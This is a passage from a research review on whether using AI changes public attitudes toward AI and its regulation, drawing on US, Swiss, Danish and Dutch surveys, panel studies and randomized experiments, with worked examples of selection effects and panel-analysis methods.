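If the gap between users and non-users is entirely due to selection, growth in use doesn't change average opinion, because new users bring their existing opinions with them. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 33 use AI. Half of the users and 30% of the non-users are favourable, for an average of 36.6%. Then 16 of the non-users, 35% of whom are favourable, start using AI. Nobody changes their mind, so the average stays at 36.6%. But favourability among users drops from 50% to about 45%, because the newcomers are less keen than the early adopters, and among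 the remaining non-users it drops from 30% to about 28%, because those who left were keener than average.

The fall in enthusiasm among users could come from people starting or stopping using AI without changing their opinions, so a pollster who tracked only users might mistake it for disappointment with AI. Movement between the two groups can't lower the national average. If that average falls, some people must have become less favourable, or the population itself must have changed.

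The formula works on real data, with a third term for light users. Multiplying each group's share of the population by its share of hopeful people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey gives

0.21 × 9 + 0.45 × 14 + 0.34 × 29 ≈ 18,

and 18% is what the centre reports for the whole country.

The change since spring looks like the reverse of the imaginary example. Heavy users fell from about 38% of adults to 34%, and non-users rose from 16% to 21%. The share of heavy users who were hopeful rose from 23% to 29%, while the share of hopeful non-users slipped from 11% to 9%. Yet the national figure barely moved, from 17% to 18%. This is what would happen if lukewarm users cut back and kept their opinions. Sampling error could also produce changes of this size in the groups. But if the gap between heavy users and non-users measured the effect of use, its growth from 12 points to 20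 in four months would be odd.

On the same figures, if heavy use were the whole reason heavy users' views differ, and every American became a heavy user, the share hopeful about AI would rise from 18% to 29%. The share who think the government has done too little would fall from 68% to 63%, so a clear majority would still want more regulation. This estimate could be wrong if traits such as income hide a larger effect, or if later products affect people differently from today's.

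### Whether acceptance has followed use in the United States

Later survey results can be used to test Gallup's suggestion that acceptance may follow use. Pew's question about concern is the best measure because Pew has asked it for years. Its wording changed once, when Pew dropped the 2021 version's description of AI as computer programs designed to learn human tasks. The change probably mattered little, since concern was 37% with the old wording in 2021 and 38% with the new wording in 2022.

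Most of the rise in concern about AI came before the summer of 2023 (see the first section), and the figures have hardly moved since. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults were more concerned than excited in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 11% to 10% to 9% over the same period.

Chatbot use grew over the same period. Pew reworded its question about chatbot use too, asking in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. The older wording counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change probably made the growth look smaller than it was. Gottfried and colleagues report that, on a question with the same wording in both years, the share of adults who say they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% to 36%.

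If using AI lowered concern by 20 points, the growth in use should have lowered the national figure by about 3 points, from 51% to 48%. Instead it rose by 1 point. If the 2024 poll was about as precise as the 2026 one, the 95% interval for the change is roughly −1.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes a 3-point fall.

On this measure, acceptance has not risen with use so far. Use may have no effect on concern, which would leave almost no change to explain. Or use may reduce concern substantially while something else, such as bad news about AI, raised it by about 4 points among users and non-users alike. National totals can't separate these explanations. They also would not show a smaller effect. If use reduced concern by 5 points, the growth in use would have lowered the average by less than 1 point.

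Quinnipiac University's American poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), similarly reports that AI use grew while more people came to think AI does more harm than good in daily life and education.

### The rise in concern among young adults

The national figure is flat, but there are large changes within age groups. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* with data on chatbot use from Gottfried and colleagues.

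| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% | 23% |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2021 and the most likely to use chatbots in 2026. Their concern rose by 16 points in two years, far more than sampling error could explain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity with AI reliably makes people more comfortable with it.

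The survey evidence doesn't show that familiarity increases concern either. Concern fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64 while their use of chatbots grew. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT use rose in every age group except the under-30s, whose use was already high. Over roughly the same year, concern rose by 8 points among under-30s and fell by 5 among people aged 50 to 64, which fits Gallup's suggestion. But it also rose by 3 points in each of the other two groups, where use was growing. Four age groups are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

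Jobs are one plausible reason for young adults' concern. Pew Research Center found that the share of all adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University found that Generation Z, its youngest group, was the most pessimistic about jobs. A graduate who finds a chatbot excellent may worry about finding a first job for that reason. Using a capable product could then make someone like the product more but like the prospect of further development less.

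### Trust in companies and government

Trust in AI companies hasn't risen with use either, as the first section reported. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026.

Party politics explains these figures better than use does. Gottfried and colleagues found that distrust of government regulation fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Confidence in companies did not differ meaningfully by party two years earlier, but now 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in them. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate, 49% and 50%, so a difference in use can't account for the split.

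People can also think well of AI products while suspecting their makers' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of Americans thought that AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 49% believed both. Another useful answer from a chatbot gives these people no reason to trust its developer more, because they never doubted that the product could be useful.

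AI users and non-users have both become more opposed to local data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026. It rose by 11 points among non-users and by 12 among both light and heavy users. Even among heavy users, who rely on data centres the most, 60% don't want one nearby. The rise was probably a period effect, meaning a change that affects everyone at about the same time, because a change caused by using AI should have differed between the groups.

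### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of public acceptance of AI from before ChatGPT existed. It surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in early 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Both samples rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner.

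Averaged across the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, while the share calling AI "rather" or "definitely" acceptable fell from about 36% to 32%. The share of people who wanted a human to decide with no AI involved also rose, from 18% to 26%, and support for letting AI decide under human supervision fell from 30% to 26%.

By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, up from none. If trying it had made people 20 points more accepting, acceptance should have risen by 9 points. It fell by 4 points, so something else would have had to lower it by 13. A large positive effect of use therefore looks less plausible here than in the American data, where use grew by only 16 points.

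The surveys are limited evidence about the effect of using AI, though, because trying a chatbot once gives a person little experience. The questions were also about being subject to an AI system's decision, not about choosing to use AI, and a person can enjoy ChatGPT without wanting software to decide on parole. Baumann and colleagues think that media coverage played a major part in the change, since news about AI increased sharply in Switzerland between the surveys. They also found that acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees but fell among people with less education. Even a period effect, such as news that reaches everyone, can therefore widen the gaps between groups.

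## Studies that follow the same people over time

Baumann and colleagues surveyed different people in Switzerland each time, so they could not show whose opinion had changed. Panel studies can show this because the same people answer each time. In the most informative panel, from Denmark, people who later used ChatGPT already had more favourable views before it existed than people who did not go on to use it. Use was linked to new opinions mainly among people who had been undecided. Smaller panels suggest that trust in AI tools often rises at first and then changes in different directions for different people.

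### A Danish panel that began before ChatGPT

In the spring of 2022, researchers asked people in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. They asked again in 2024, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and also asked whether people had used it. The idea came from patients and relatives who advised a diabetes clinic, some of whom said that trying ChatGPT had changed their view of AI. The analysis covers 5,899 people who answered both surveys, of whom 1,195 (20%) had tried ChatGPT by 2024. The table shows what the two groups thought in 2022.

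| View of AI in healthcare in 2022 | Later tried ChatGPT | Did not try ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62% | 35% |
| Benefits equal risks | 17% | 19% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Don't know | 19% | 43% |

ChatGPT cannot have caused this 27-point gap in favourable views, because nobody had used it yet. The gap is direct evidence of selection, and it is large. Gallup found a 36-point gap between daily users of generative AI and people who never use it, though on a different question and in a different country. A pollster who surveyed these Danes only in 2024 could easily have concluded that ChatGPT caused a difference that existed before its release.

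About half of the gap exists because more of the future non-users had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, 76% of future users and 61% of future non-users saw net benefits, a difference of 15 points.

Views also shifted most clearly with use among people who had been undecided. Of the 226 people who were unsure in 2022 and later used ChatGPT, 65 (29%) saw net benefits two years later, compared with 272 (14%) of the 2,010 unsure people who never tried it. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting the sample to resemble the local population, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 3.21 (95% confidence interval 2.34 to 4.40) for moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure. In the raw figures, users were about twice as likely as non-users to make this change, and the odds ratio does not mean they were three times as likely.

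People who already had an opinion in 2022 did not become detectably more positive or negative if they tried ChatGPT, but those who tried it were less likely to switch to "don't know". Among people who had seen net benefits, the odds of switching to "don't know" were about a third as high for users as for non-users.

If ChatGPT caused the whole 15-point difference among the undecided, it moved roughly 34 people to "benefits", or 3% of everyone who tried it. Using it may also have stopped some people from losing a favourable view, which would make the total effect larger. Even so, 3% is small compared with the 27-point gap that existed at the start.

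Meanwhile the sample as a whole grew more negative. The share who saw net benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw net risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Opinion worsened among both users and non-users, but less among users. A period effect could therefore have made everyone more negative, while use slightly offset it for some people.

The favourable effect is less clear without the weighting. In the unweighted analysis, unsure people who tried ChatGPT had higher odds of moving to "benefits" (odds ratio 2.92) but also to "risks" (2.35). Users in the sample were 61 on average and non-users 66, and weighting gives the younger members more influence. The researchers suggest that older undecided people may react to ChatGPT differently from younger ones. Both analyses support the more cautious conclusion that unsure people who tried ChatGPT were more likely to form an opinion. In the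 Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, too, far more non-users than heavy users had no view on AI in medical research.

The Danish panel doesn't show whether use came first. The researchers asked about ChatGPT only in 2024, so some people may have tried it because their interest in AI had already grown in 2023 for another reason. Only 155 of the 1,195 users used ChatGPT often, and the rest had merely tried it. The question was also about AI in healthcare, which most of these people had not used, rather than the conduct of AI developers.

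### Separating a person's changes from differences between people

With three or more rounds of questions, known as waves, researchers can go beyond a before-and-after comparison and check whether a person's views change when that person's use changes. The table gives invented figures for four people who rate their trust in a chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Person | Weekly hours of use, January | Weekly hours of use, July | Trust, January | Trust, July |
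|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 9 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In both months, people who used the chatbot more trusted it more. In a comparison of Ana, Ben and Chloe, four extra hours of use went with two extra points of trust. But each of them came to trust it less as their own use increased.

A within-person analysis isolates these changes by subtracting each person's average from each of their answers, a step called person-mean centring. Ana averaged 2 hours and a trust rating of 2.5, so her January answers become −1 hour and +0.5 points, and her July answers become +1 hour and −0.5 points. Ben's and Chloe's centred figures are the same as Ana's. The subtraction has removed the lasting differences between them, such as a general liking for technology.

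Use still may not have caused the fall in trust. Dev's trust also fell by a point, although Dev's use did not change, so bad news about chatbots could explain all four cases.

A cross-lagged panel model addresses a different problem, the direction of cause and effect. It predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

trust₂ = *a*·trust₁ + *b*·use₁

use₂ = *c*·use₁ + *d*·trust₁

The subscripts mark the first and second waves, and the full model adds an error term to each line. The coefficient *b* measures whether, among people who started with the same trust in AI, those who used it more at first trusted it more later. The coefficient *d* measures the reverse, whether people who trusted AI more at first used it more later. If *b* were 0.1, ten extra hours of use a week in January would predict one extra point of trust in July.

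*Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence* followed conservatory musicians over three waves and found positive relationships in both directions. Practising with AI predicted better self-regulated learning (the ability to plan and monitor one's own study) later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31. Earlier self-regulated learning also predicted more practice with AI, with a coefficient of 0.24.

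The ordinary cross-lagged model can still make lasting differences between people look like effects. Suppose Ben is an enthusiast whose trust is usually 5, but he answers 4 on a bad day in January. In July he answers 5 again. His heavy use in January seems to predict a rise in trust, but his enthusiasm explains both the heavy use and the return to 5. The random-intercept version deals with this by estimating each person's usual levels of use and trust and analysing only departures from them. It needs at least three waves of data, and it can't remove the influence of events that change a person's use and trust together.

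### Six surveys of American AI users

The most detailed panel on everyday AI use comes from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025, starting with 1,007 people. Its paper *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists trust and willingness to hand tasks to AI and disclose information to it among the project's subjects. These subjects are closer to autonomy and data practices than the Danish question was.

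Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* is the analysis that bears most directly on autonomy. At each wave, people rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI system, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions. Ehrhardt planned to test whether a change in usefulness or creepiness predicts a person's trust two months later, and whether trust then predicts delegation. Ehrhardt also planned to test whether losses of trust matter more than gains. If they do, that would support the research on algorithm aversion.

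Ehrhardt's conference abstract describes these tests but does not report their results. In January 2026, IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* still described analysis of the data as in progress. IWM has made the data public, so other researchers could run the tests.

Two other analyses of the panel do report results, and neither found that people grow steadily closer to AI. In *From Tools to Companions?*, Luther and Sarigül found that people increasingly saw AI as a tool. The researchers had expected people to see it increasingly as a social partner. Participants' intention to use AI started high and then declined, with a slight upturn. Most of the panel already used AI, so their intentions had more room to fall than to rise. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that people grow more enthusiastic with each month of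 use.

Klein and Utz, in *Tool or Social Actor?*, followed active users over four waves and asked what made AI seem credible. Within each wave, whether people saw AI as a tool or as a social actor was linked to how credible they found it. Enjoyment, perceived intelligence and the sense of a social presence accounted for the link. Using a random-intercept model, Klein and Utz did not find the same links within individuals over time. The links within each wave may reflect lasting differences between people, or the changes may happen faster than surveys two months apart can detect.

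The panel also shows how dropout can make a trend hard to interpret. Henestrosa (2025) reports in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, a draft description of the data, that 514 of the original 1,007 people remained by the sixth wave. The share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%, but this could have happened without anyone starting to use AI, if non-users were more likely to drop out.

The study began with about 766 users and 241 non-users and ended with about 459 and 55. If nobody switched groups, 40% of users and 77% of non-users dropped out. That is possible, since people who don't use AI have less reason to keep answering questions about it. But probably some non-users dropped out and others started using AI, and working out how many did each requires individual participants' records.

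Dropout can distort measured attitudes in the same way. If half of a panel of 100 users rate their trust at 4 and half at 2, the average is 3. If 10 of the trusting users and 30 of the distrustful ones then leave, the average rises to 3.3, although nobody's trust has changed. Comparing each remaining person only with their own earlier answers removes that error, but it doesn't show how trust changed among the people who left, some of whom may have left because AI had disappointed them.

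### How trust in a tool develops

The first weeks of use can be more informative than a year of later surveys because people's impressions are still forming. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students in California, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The students rated their trust in Copilot before and after a lecture where they tried it on a small task, and again after a 10-day project where they used it to add a feature to a large program.

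Students' average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 on a five-point scale to 3.08 after the lecture and 3.15 after the project, but these changes were not statistically significant. The clearest gain was in students' sense that they could predict how Copilot would behave, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture.

Behind the averages, students increasingly diverged. Asked directly how their trust had changed, they gave the following answers.

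| Change in trust | After the lecture | After the 10-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| No change | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

The share of students with reduced trust in Copilot more than doubled after they used it on a demanding task. Over half of the students whose trust fell mentioned its incorrect code, and over half said that it needed a competent programmer to take over part of the work. Among students whose trust rose, 57% mentioned its correct code. Whether trust rose or fell seems to have depended on how well Copilot worked for each student. If the same happens among AI users generally, gains and losses in trust could largely cancel out.

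The study had no comparison group, and the lecture also explained how language models work, so some of the early gain may come from knowledge rather than use. The instructor showed students some of Copilot's mistakes, which few people see when they first open a chatbot.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* also found an early change that levelled off. The share of respondents who considered AI use at work legitimate, rather than cheating, rose from 57% in the first wave to 69% in the second, and was 70% in the third. The mere exposure effect would produce this pattern, because each further exposure has less effect. But the spread of workplace rules that allow AI could also produce it, by changing what people consider cheating whether or not they use AI themselves.

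In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times. They distinguished three kinds of trust: calculative (based on weighing gains and losses), cognitive (a judgement that the system is reliable) and affective (emotional). In a cross-lagged model, calculative and cognitive trust influenced each other, and so did cognitive and affective trust.

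If use starts this process, a person who adopts AI because it saves time could become emotionally attached to it, which could make its benefits look larger, a pattern that resembles the affect heuristic. Yamamoto and colleagues found that calculative trust predicted how critically employees later thought about AI, but they did not find that affective trust did, so their results give no sign that growing attachment weakens people's scrutiny. The results also concern trust in AI, not in its developers.

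A simpler weakness of some workplace panels is that they ask different questions before and after people use the product. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a state transport department before they received Copilot, an AI assistant, and again in their eighth week of using it. The first survey asked what they expected and the second what they had experienced. A difference between the answers could mean that employees' trust in Copilot had changed, or only that Copilot wasn't what they had expected.

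*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, described in the first section, followed people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. Their positive and negative attitudes barely changed during the experiment, but both weakened over the following year. Negative attitudes weakened more, and only 18% of participants became more negative that year. This could be habituation, or it could equally be waning interest in a subject that was no longer new.

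This panel has a comparison group of a kind, because the original experiment required some participants to use a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day while the others carried on as usual. A year later, the assigned users scored slightly higher on both positive attitudes (3.71 against 3.55) and negative ones (3.21 against 3.11). Both differences could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the 95% interval for the difference in positive attitudes runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations, so a moderate lasting effect remains possible.

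In the same panel, average dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, so most people stayed near the bottom. Only 41% reported any increase, so a minority who came to rely on AI much more could have produced most of the change.

### News coverage and opinion in the Netherlands

News coverage is the most obvious alternative to product use as an explanation for changing opinions, and a Dutch panel study tested it directly. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. They also collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT and used software to classify the tone of each sentence about it. They combined this data with the outlets each person usually read to estimate how much positive and negative coverage that person had seen.

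Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88% in those months, and people who read more coverage learned of it sooner. But the tone of the coverage, which did not become more negative, made no detectable difference to whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse.

This is weaker evidence against the influence of news than it first appears. The method compares readers of different outlets, so it can detect an effect only where the outlets' coverage differs. If every newspaper reports the same alarming story, all readers may become more worried, and the comparison will not detect the change. Baumann and colleagues suspected this kind of period effect in Switzerland. Dubèl and colleagues also inferred what people read from their usual habits, rather than tracking which articles they opened.

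Across the four surveys that Dubèl and colleagues analyzed, opinion of ChatGPT's effect on society hardly changed and stayed slightly negative. On a scale from 1 ("worse") to 7 ("better"), the average was 3.58 in the first survey, 3.32 in the second and 3.59 in the last. They report that views became slightly more positive, but their statistical model predicts each answer from the previous one, so its trend can begin only with the second survey, when the average was lowest.

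Even that comparison mixes different groups, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question. Those who learned of it in the autumn may have been less interested in technology than those who knew of it in January. Including them could keep the average from rising even if everyone else grew more positive about ChatGPT.

The panel could also have tested the effect of use. Its question on awareness had separate answers for people who had only heard of ChatGPT, people who had tried it and people who used it regularly. Dubèl and colleagues combined the three into one category because they were studying the news.

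Repeated questioning changed how some participants answered. Some who had said they knew of ChatGPT later said they had never heard of it. Dubèl and colleagues suspected that these people had learned they could skip questions that way, and removed them. The surveys may also have introduced some participants to ChatGPT. Answering questions about AI for a year makes participants somewhat less representative of people who haven't done so.

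### The missing panel on regulation and developers

The studies that follow individuals measure liking, trust in a tool and willingness to delegate. None of these panels measures whether people change their minds about regulating AI, or about the companies that develop it, after they start using it, and no other published panel appears to. The claim that use makes people more tolerant of frontier development therefore still depends on comparisons between users and non-users, which the Danish results show can mislead.

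Some of the necessary data may already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people about regulation and AI use in the spring and the summer, but it published the results for each survey separately. Linking each person's two sets of answers would show whether people who started using AI, or used it more, became less likely to say that the government had done too little. However, few people will have gone from no use to regular use in only four months.

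A better test would be longer and larger. Suppose a panel followed 2,000 adults for two years, and 16% of them took up chatbots while 51% never did, in line with Pew's figures for 2024 to 2026. That would give 320 new users to compare with 1,020 non-users. If 30% of people changed their answer on regulation in one direction or the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 7 percentage points. The panel could detect a large effect of use but would probably miss a 3-point effect, which would take roughly 11,000 people to detect.

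## Experiments that assign people to use AI

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI can rule out the possibility that something else made people both more interested in AI and more favourable to it, which panels can't do. In the experiments so far, short periods of use have mostly made people more favourable to AI or more comfortable with it. There is less evidence on regulation. One experiment found that using ChatGPT lowered support for government limits on AI, while another found no change but was too small to detect a modest one.

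### Half an hour of work with ChatGPT

The experiment that comes closest to measuring acceptance took place in the United Kingdom in July 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts, recruited by the polling company YouGov. They encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex text. Participants then answered questions about AI and politics. The tasks and questions together typically took about 28 minutes. Participants earned twice YouGov's usual rate, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

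People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to agree that people like them would benefit from AI and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity and that the government should limit the use of some forms of AI. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 6 points when opinion is evenly divided, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

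Haslberger and colleagues had publicly registered the opposite prediction, that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would worry more about their jobs and think worse of AI. Few people in either group expected to lose their jobs to technology, and the share was about the same in both. Researchers can often find some analysis that supports what they already believe, so a result that contradicts their own prediction is more credible.

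The ChatGPT group also wanted the government to do more for workers. The effect was clearest for training and weaker for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits. One sentence in the working paper attributes the extra support to the control group, but a University of St.Gallen summary of the research, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), confirms that it came from the people who used ChatGPT. The abstract of the published version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage against the machine?* (2025), makes the narrower claim that support rose for "activating" social policy, which means help getting or keeping work, such as retraining.

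Haslberger and colleagues think that participants who found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about workers who would not. The researchers did not preregister this explanation, so it needs a separate test. The same half-hour made people less supportive of limiting AI and more supportive of government help with its consequences. A poll that asked only whether the government should "do more about AI" could have missed both changes, because one lowers support for government action and the other raises it.

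Using ChatGPT raised agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks by 10 points among men and about 1 point among women, but the sample had too few women to establish that this difference was real. If it was real, the average effect would be smaller in the wider population than in the sample, because men were over-represented, although the researchers used weights to adjust for this.

### How lasting and how general the effect is

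One result suggests that some of the changes were temporary. People who had used ChatGPT placed themselves further left on a 0-to-10 political scale, but half an hour with a chatbot is unlikely to change anyone's ideology. They answered this question after the ones on social policy, and Haslberger and colleagues suspect that they wanted to be consistent with the answers they had just given. Views on AI could have shifted for equally short-lived reasons, such as satisfaction at finishing a task quickly.

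Another possible reason is demand effects, where participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The researchers asked the ChatGPT group for their opinions on AI just after having them use an AI product, so some may have been polite about AI. But politeness doesn't explain why the group also wanted more government support for workers.

National survey data give another reason to doubt that the full effect lasts. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's American survey, heavy users were 8 points less likely than non-users to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI. If half an hour with ChatGPT permanently lowered support for limits by 7 to 10 points, we would expect a wider gap, because heavy users have spent far more than half an hour with AI and probably supported limits less to begin with. The countries and questions differ, so this comparison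 is only suggestive.

Everyone in the sample had already signed up for ChatGPT, though 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it at least weekly. The control group therefore included experienced users, and the experiment measured the effect of one more session rather than the effect of starting to use AI. Haslberger and colleagues argue that complete beginners might be more impressed, which would make their estimates conservative. But people who have chosen not to sign up could react differently, especially if they stay away because they don't trust chatbots with their personal information.

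ChatGPT was also much less capable in July 2023 than today's models, and participants used it for short pieces of text. A more capable product could be both more useful and more threatening. The researchers expect that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely, according to the University of St.Gallen. An experiment with a current agent that can do much of a participant's job might produce the fear that Haslberger and colleagues originally predicted.

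### What people do with the chatbot

*Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) tested whether the way people use ChatGPT affects their opinion of AI. In the laboratory experiment, participants used the ordinary product in three 20-minute sessions, with different groups using it in different ways. Merely using ChatGPT raised acceptance of AI, and guided exploration without a practical goal raised it especially strongly.

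Exploration also encouraged "solutionism", the vision of a world in which technology solves all major problems. Flaßhoff and colleagues warn that using AI can lead to uncritical beliefs about its future abilities. An hour with ChatGPT provides little evidence about what future AI will be able to do.

This finding helps explain why different kinds of users might reach different opinions. Someone exploring a chatbot has little reason to check its answers, while someone who needs a correct invoice will soon discover whether the chatbot can produce one. Exploration is also probably more common in the first days of use, so its effect may weaken as use becomes routine. Similarly, more of the programming students in the previous section lost trust in Copilot after a demanding project than after a short first trial.

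Guidance may also matter, because a guide can suggest requests that show a chatbot at its best. Outside the laboratory, developers often provide this guidance through advertisements and demonstrations. Guided exploration may therefore affect people more like a good product demonstration than like everyday use.

### Working for an algorithm

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them. Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested whether this experience changes views on the use of AI in government. Their experiment began in February 2023 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. King's College London summarises the experiment in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

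Margalit and Raviv surveyed American workers and then offered them more work, either rating comments for $3 or cataloguing short texts for $1. Three days later, workers learned which job they had got. Some read that an algorithm had decided, and others that a named member of the team had. Both the job and the stated decision-maker were actually assigned at random, and everyone then did the same work, although the two jobs were described differently.

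Four to seven days after the job, Margalit and Raviv surveyed the workers under a different employer's name so that the workers would not connect the questions with the job. This makes demand effects less likely than in the British experiment. In the survey, 1,502 workers said whether they supported using algorithms instead of people for public decisions, such as where police should patrol, who should receive food stamps and which defendants should get parole.

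Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job than workers with a human boss. But they were no more or less supportive of algorithms in public policy. This was true both of workers who got the job they wanted and of those who did not. Later, 73% of those with an algorithmic boss identified it correctly, so most had noticed who was in charge.

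The largest estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss on an index of support for algorithms in public policy was 0.010, with a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.025. In the same experiment, reading favourable comments about AI raised the index by about 0.044. Having an algorithmic boss could have had a small effect, but probably not one that large.

The result fits Mutz's argument that people often don't connect personal experience with political questions. It is weaker evidence about hands-on use, because these workers did not choose an AI product or use it for their own purposes.

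### The effect of information compared with experience

The task all the workers did was also a second experiment. Workers were randomly assigned to read eight expert comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to AI, or about fashion, and they rated the comments' tone. They also picked the comment they found most persuasive and explained why, so they had to pay some attention to what they read.

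These comments still affected opinions several days later. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI to punish individuals, for example in parole decisions, hardly changed.

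Workers responded even to information that went against their existing views. Those who had been sceptical of AI became more supportive after reading about its benefits, and those who had been favourable became less so after reading about its risks. The most persuasive favourable comments were about AI's accuracy and its potential to make workplaces safer. The most persuasive unfavourable comments were about racial discrimination and judging individuals by group data.

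King's College London presents the experiment as evidence that information changes opinions about AI in government while direct experience has little effect. That is what happened, but the comparison favoured information. The comments discussed issues such as accuracy and bias, which are directly relevant to whether an algorithm should make public decisions. A worker who loses a $3 job because of an algorithm's judgement learns much less about whether algorithms should decide on food stamps or parole. A fairer comparison would give people experience of a government algorithm, such as one that decides on permits or benefits, and then ask them about similar decisions. Margalit and Raviv suggest research of this kind.

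Chatbots can also provide information and experience at once, since people can talk to them about AI. *DeliberationBench* (2026) studied how chatbots influence people's views on policy proposals, and six of its twelve topics concerned interaction between people and AI chatbots. Because merely talking to a chatbot might have changed opinions on those six, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about travel.

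Both groups in that design used a chatbot, so a difference between them reflects what the chatbot said about the proposals. Measuring the effect of using a chatbot would require a third group that did not use one. If the travel group's views on AI changed more than the third group's, using the chatbot would explain the difference. The distinction matters for public opinion because a developer can influence what its chatbot tells users about AI and its regulation, and has an interest in what they hear.

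### Why ChatGPT changed opinions when an algorithmic boss did not

The British and American experiments differed in what participants did, in when they gave their opinions and in what the researchers asked.

People using ChatGPT decided what to ask and could ignore a bad answer, and the vast majority found it useful. Workers with an algorithmic boss could not change its decision, and they were less satisfied than workers with a human boss, even though the algorithm treated them no differently. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its forecasts, which suggests that this difference in control could matter a great deal.

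The questions differed just as much. Someone who has just finished a task with ChatGPT can use that experience to judge whether "people like me" will benefit from AI, but it is little help in deciding whether an algorithm should grant parole. A favourable impression may change people's answers to general questions about AI without changing their views on a particular use.

Timing is a weaker explanation. The British participants answered within minutes, while the main American survey came days later, when any effect could have faded. But Margalit and Raviv also asked about public policy immediately after the job and found no effect then either. An effect like the British one might still fade over time, but fading doesn't explain why there was none in the American experiment.

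Researchers could test whether control or the choice of questions better explains the results by randomly assigning people either to use an AI tool or to work under an algorithm, then asking both groups the general and the specific questions. Control would be the better explanation if only the tool users became more favourable, and did so on both kinds of question. The choice of questions would be the better explanation if both groups changed their general views but neither changed its views on parole.

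Questions about frontier development are more like the parole question than the question about personal benefit. This suggests that using AI would affect views on frontier development less than it affects general views of AI, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

### Comfort rises while support for regulation stays the same

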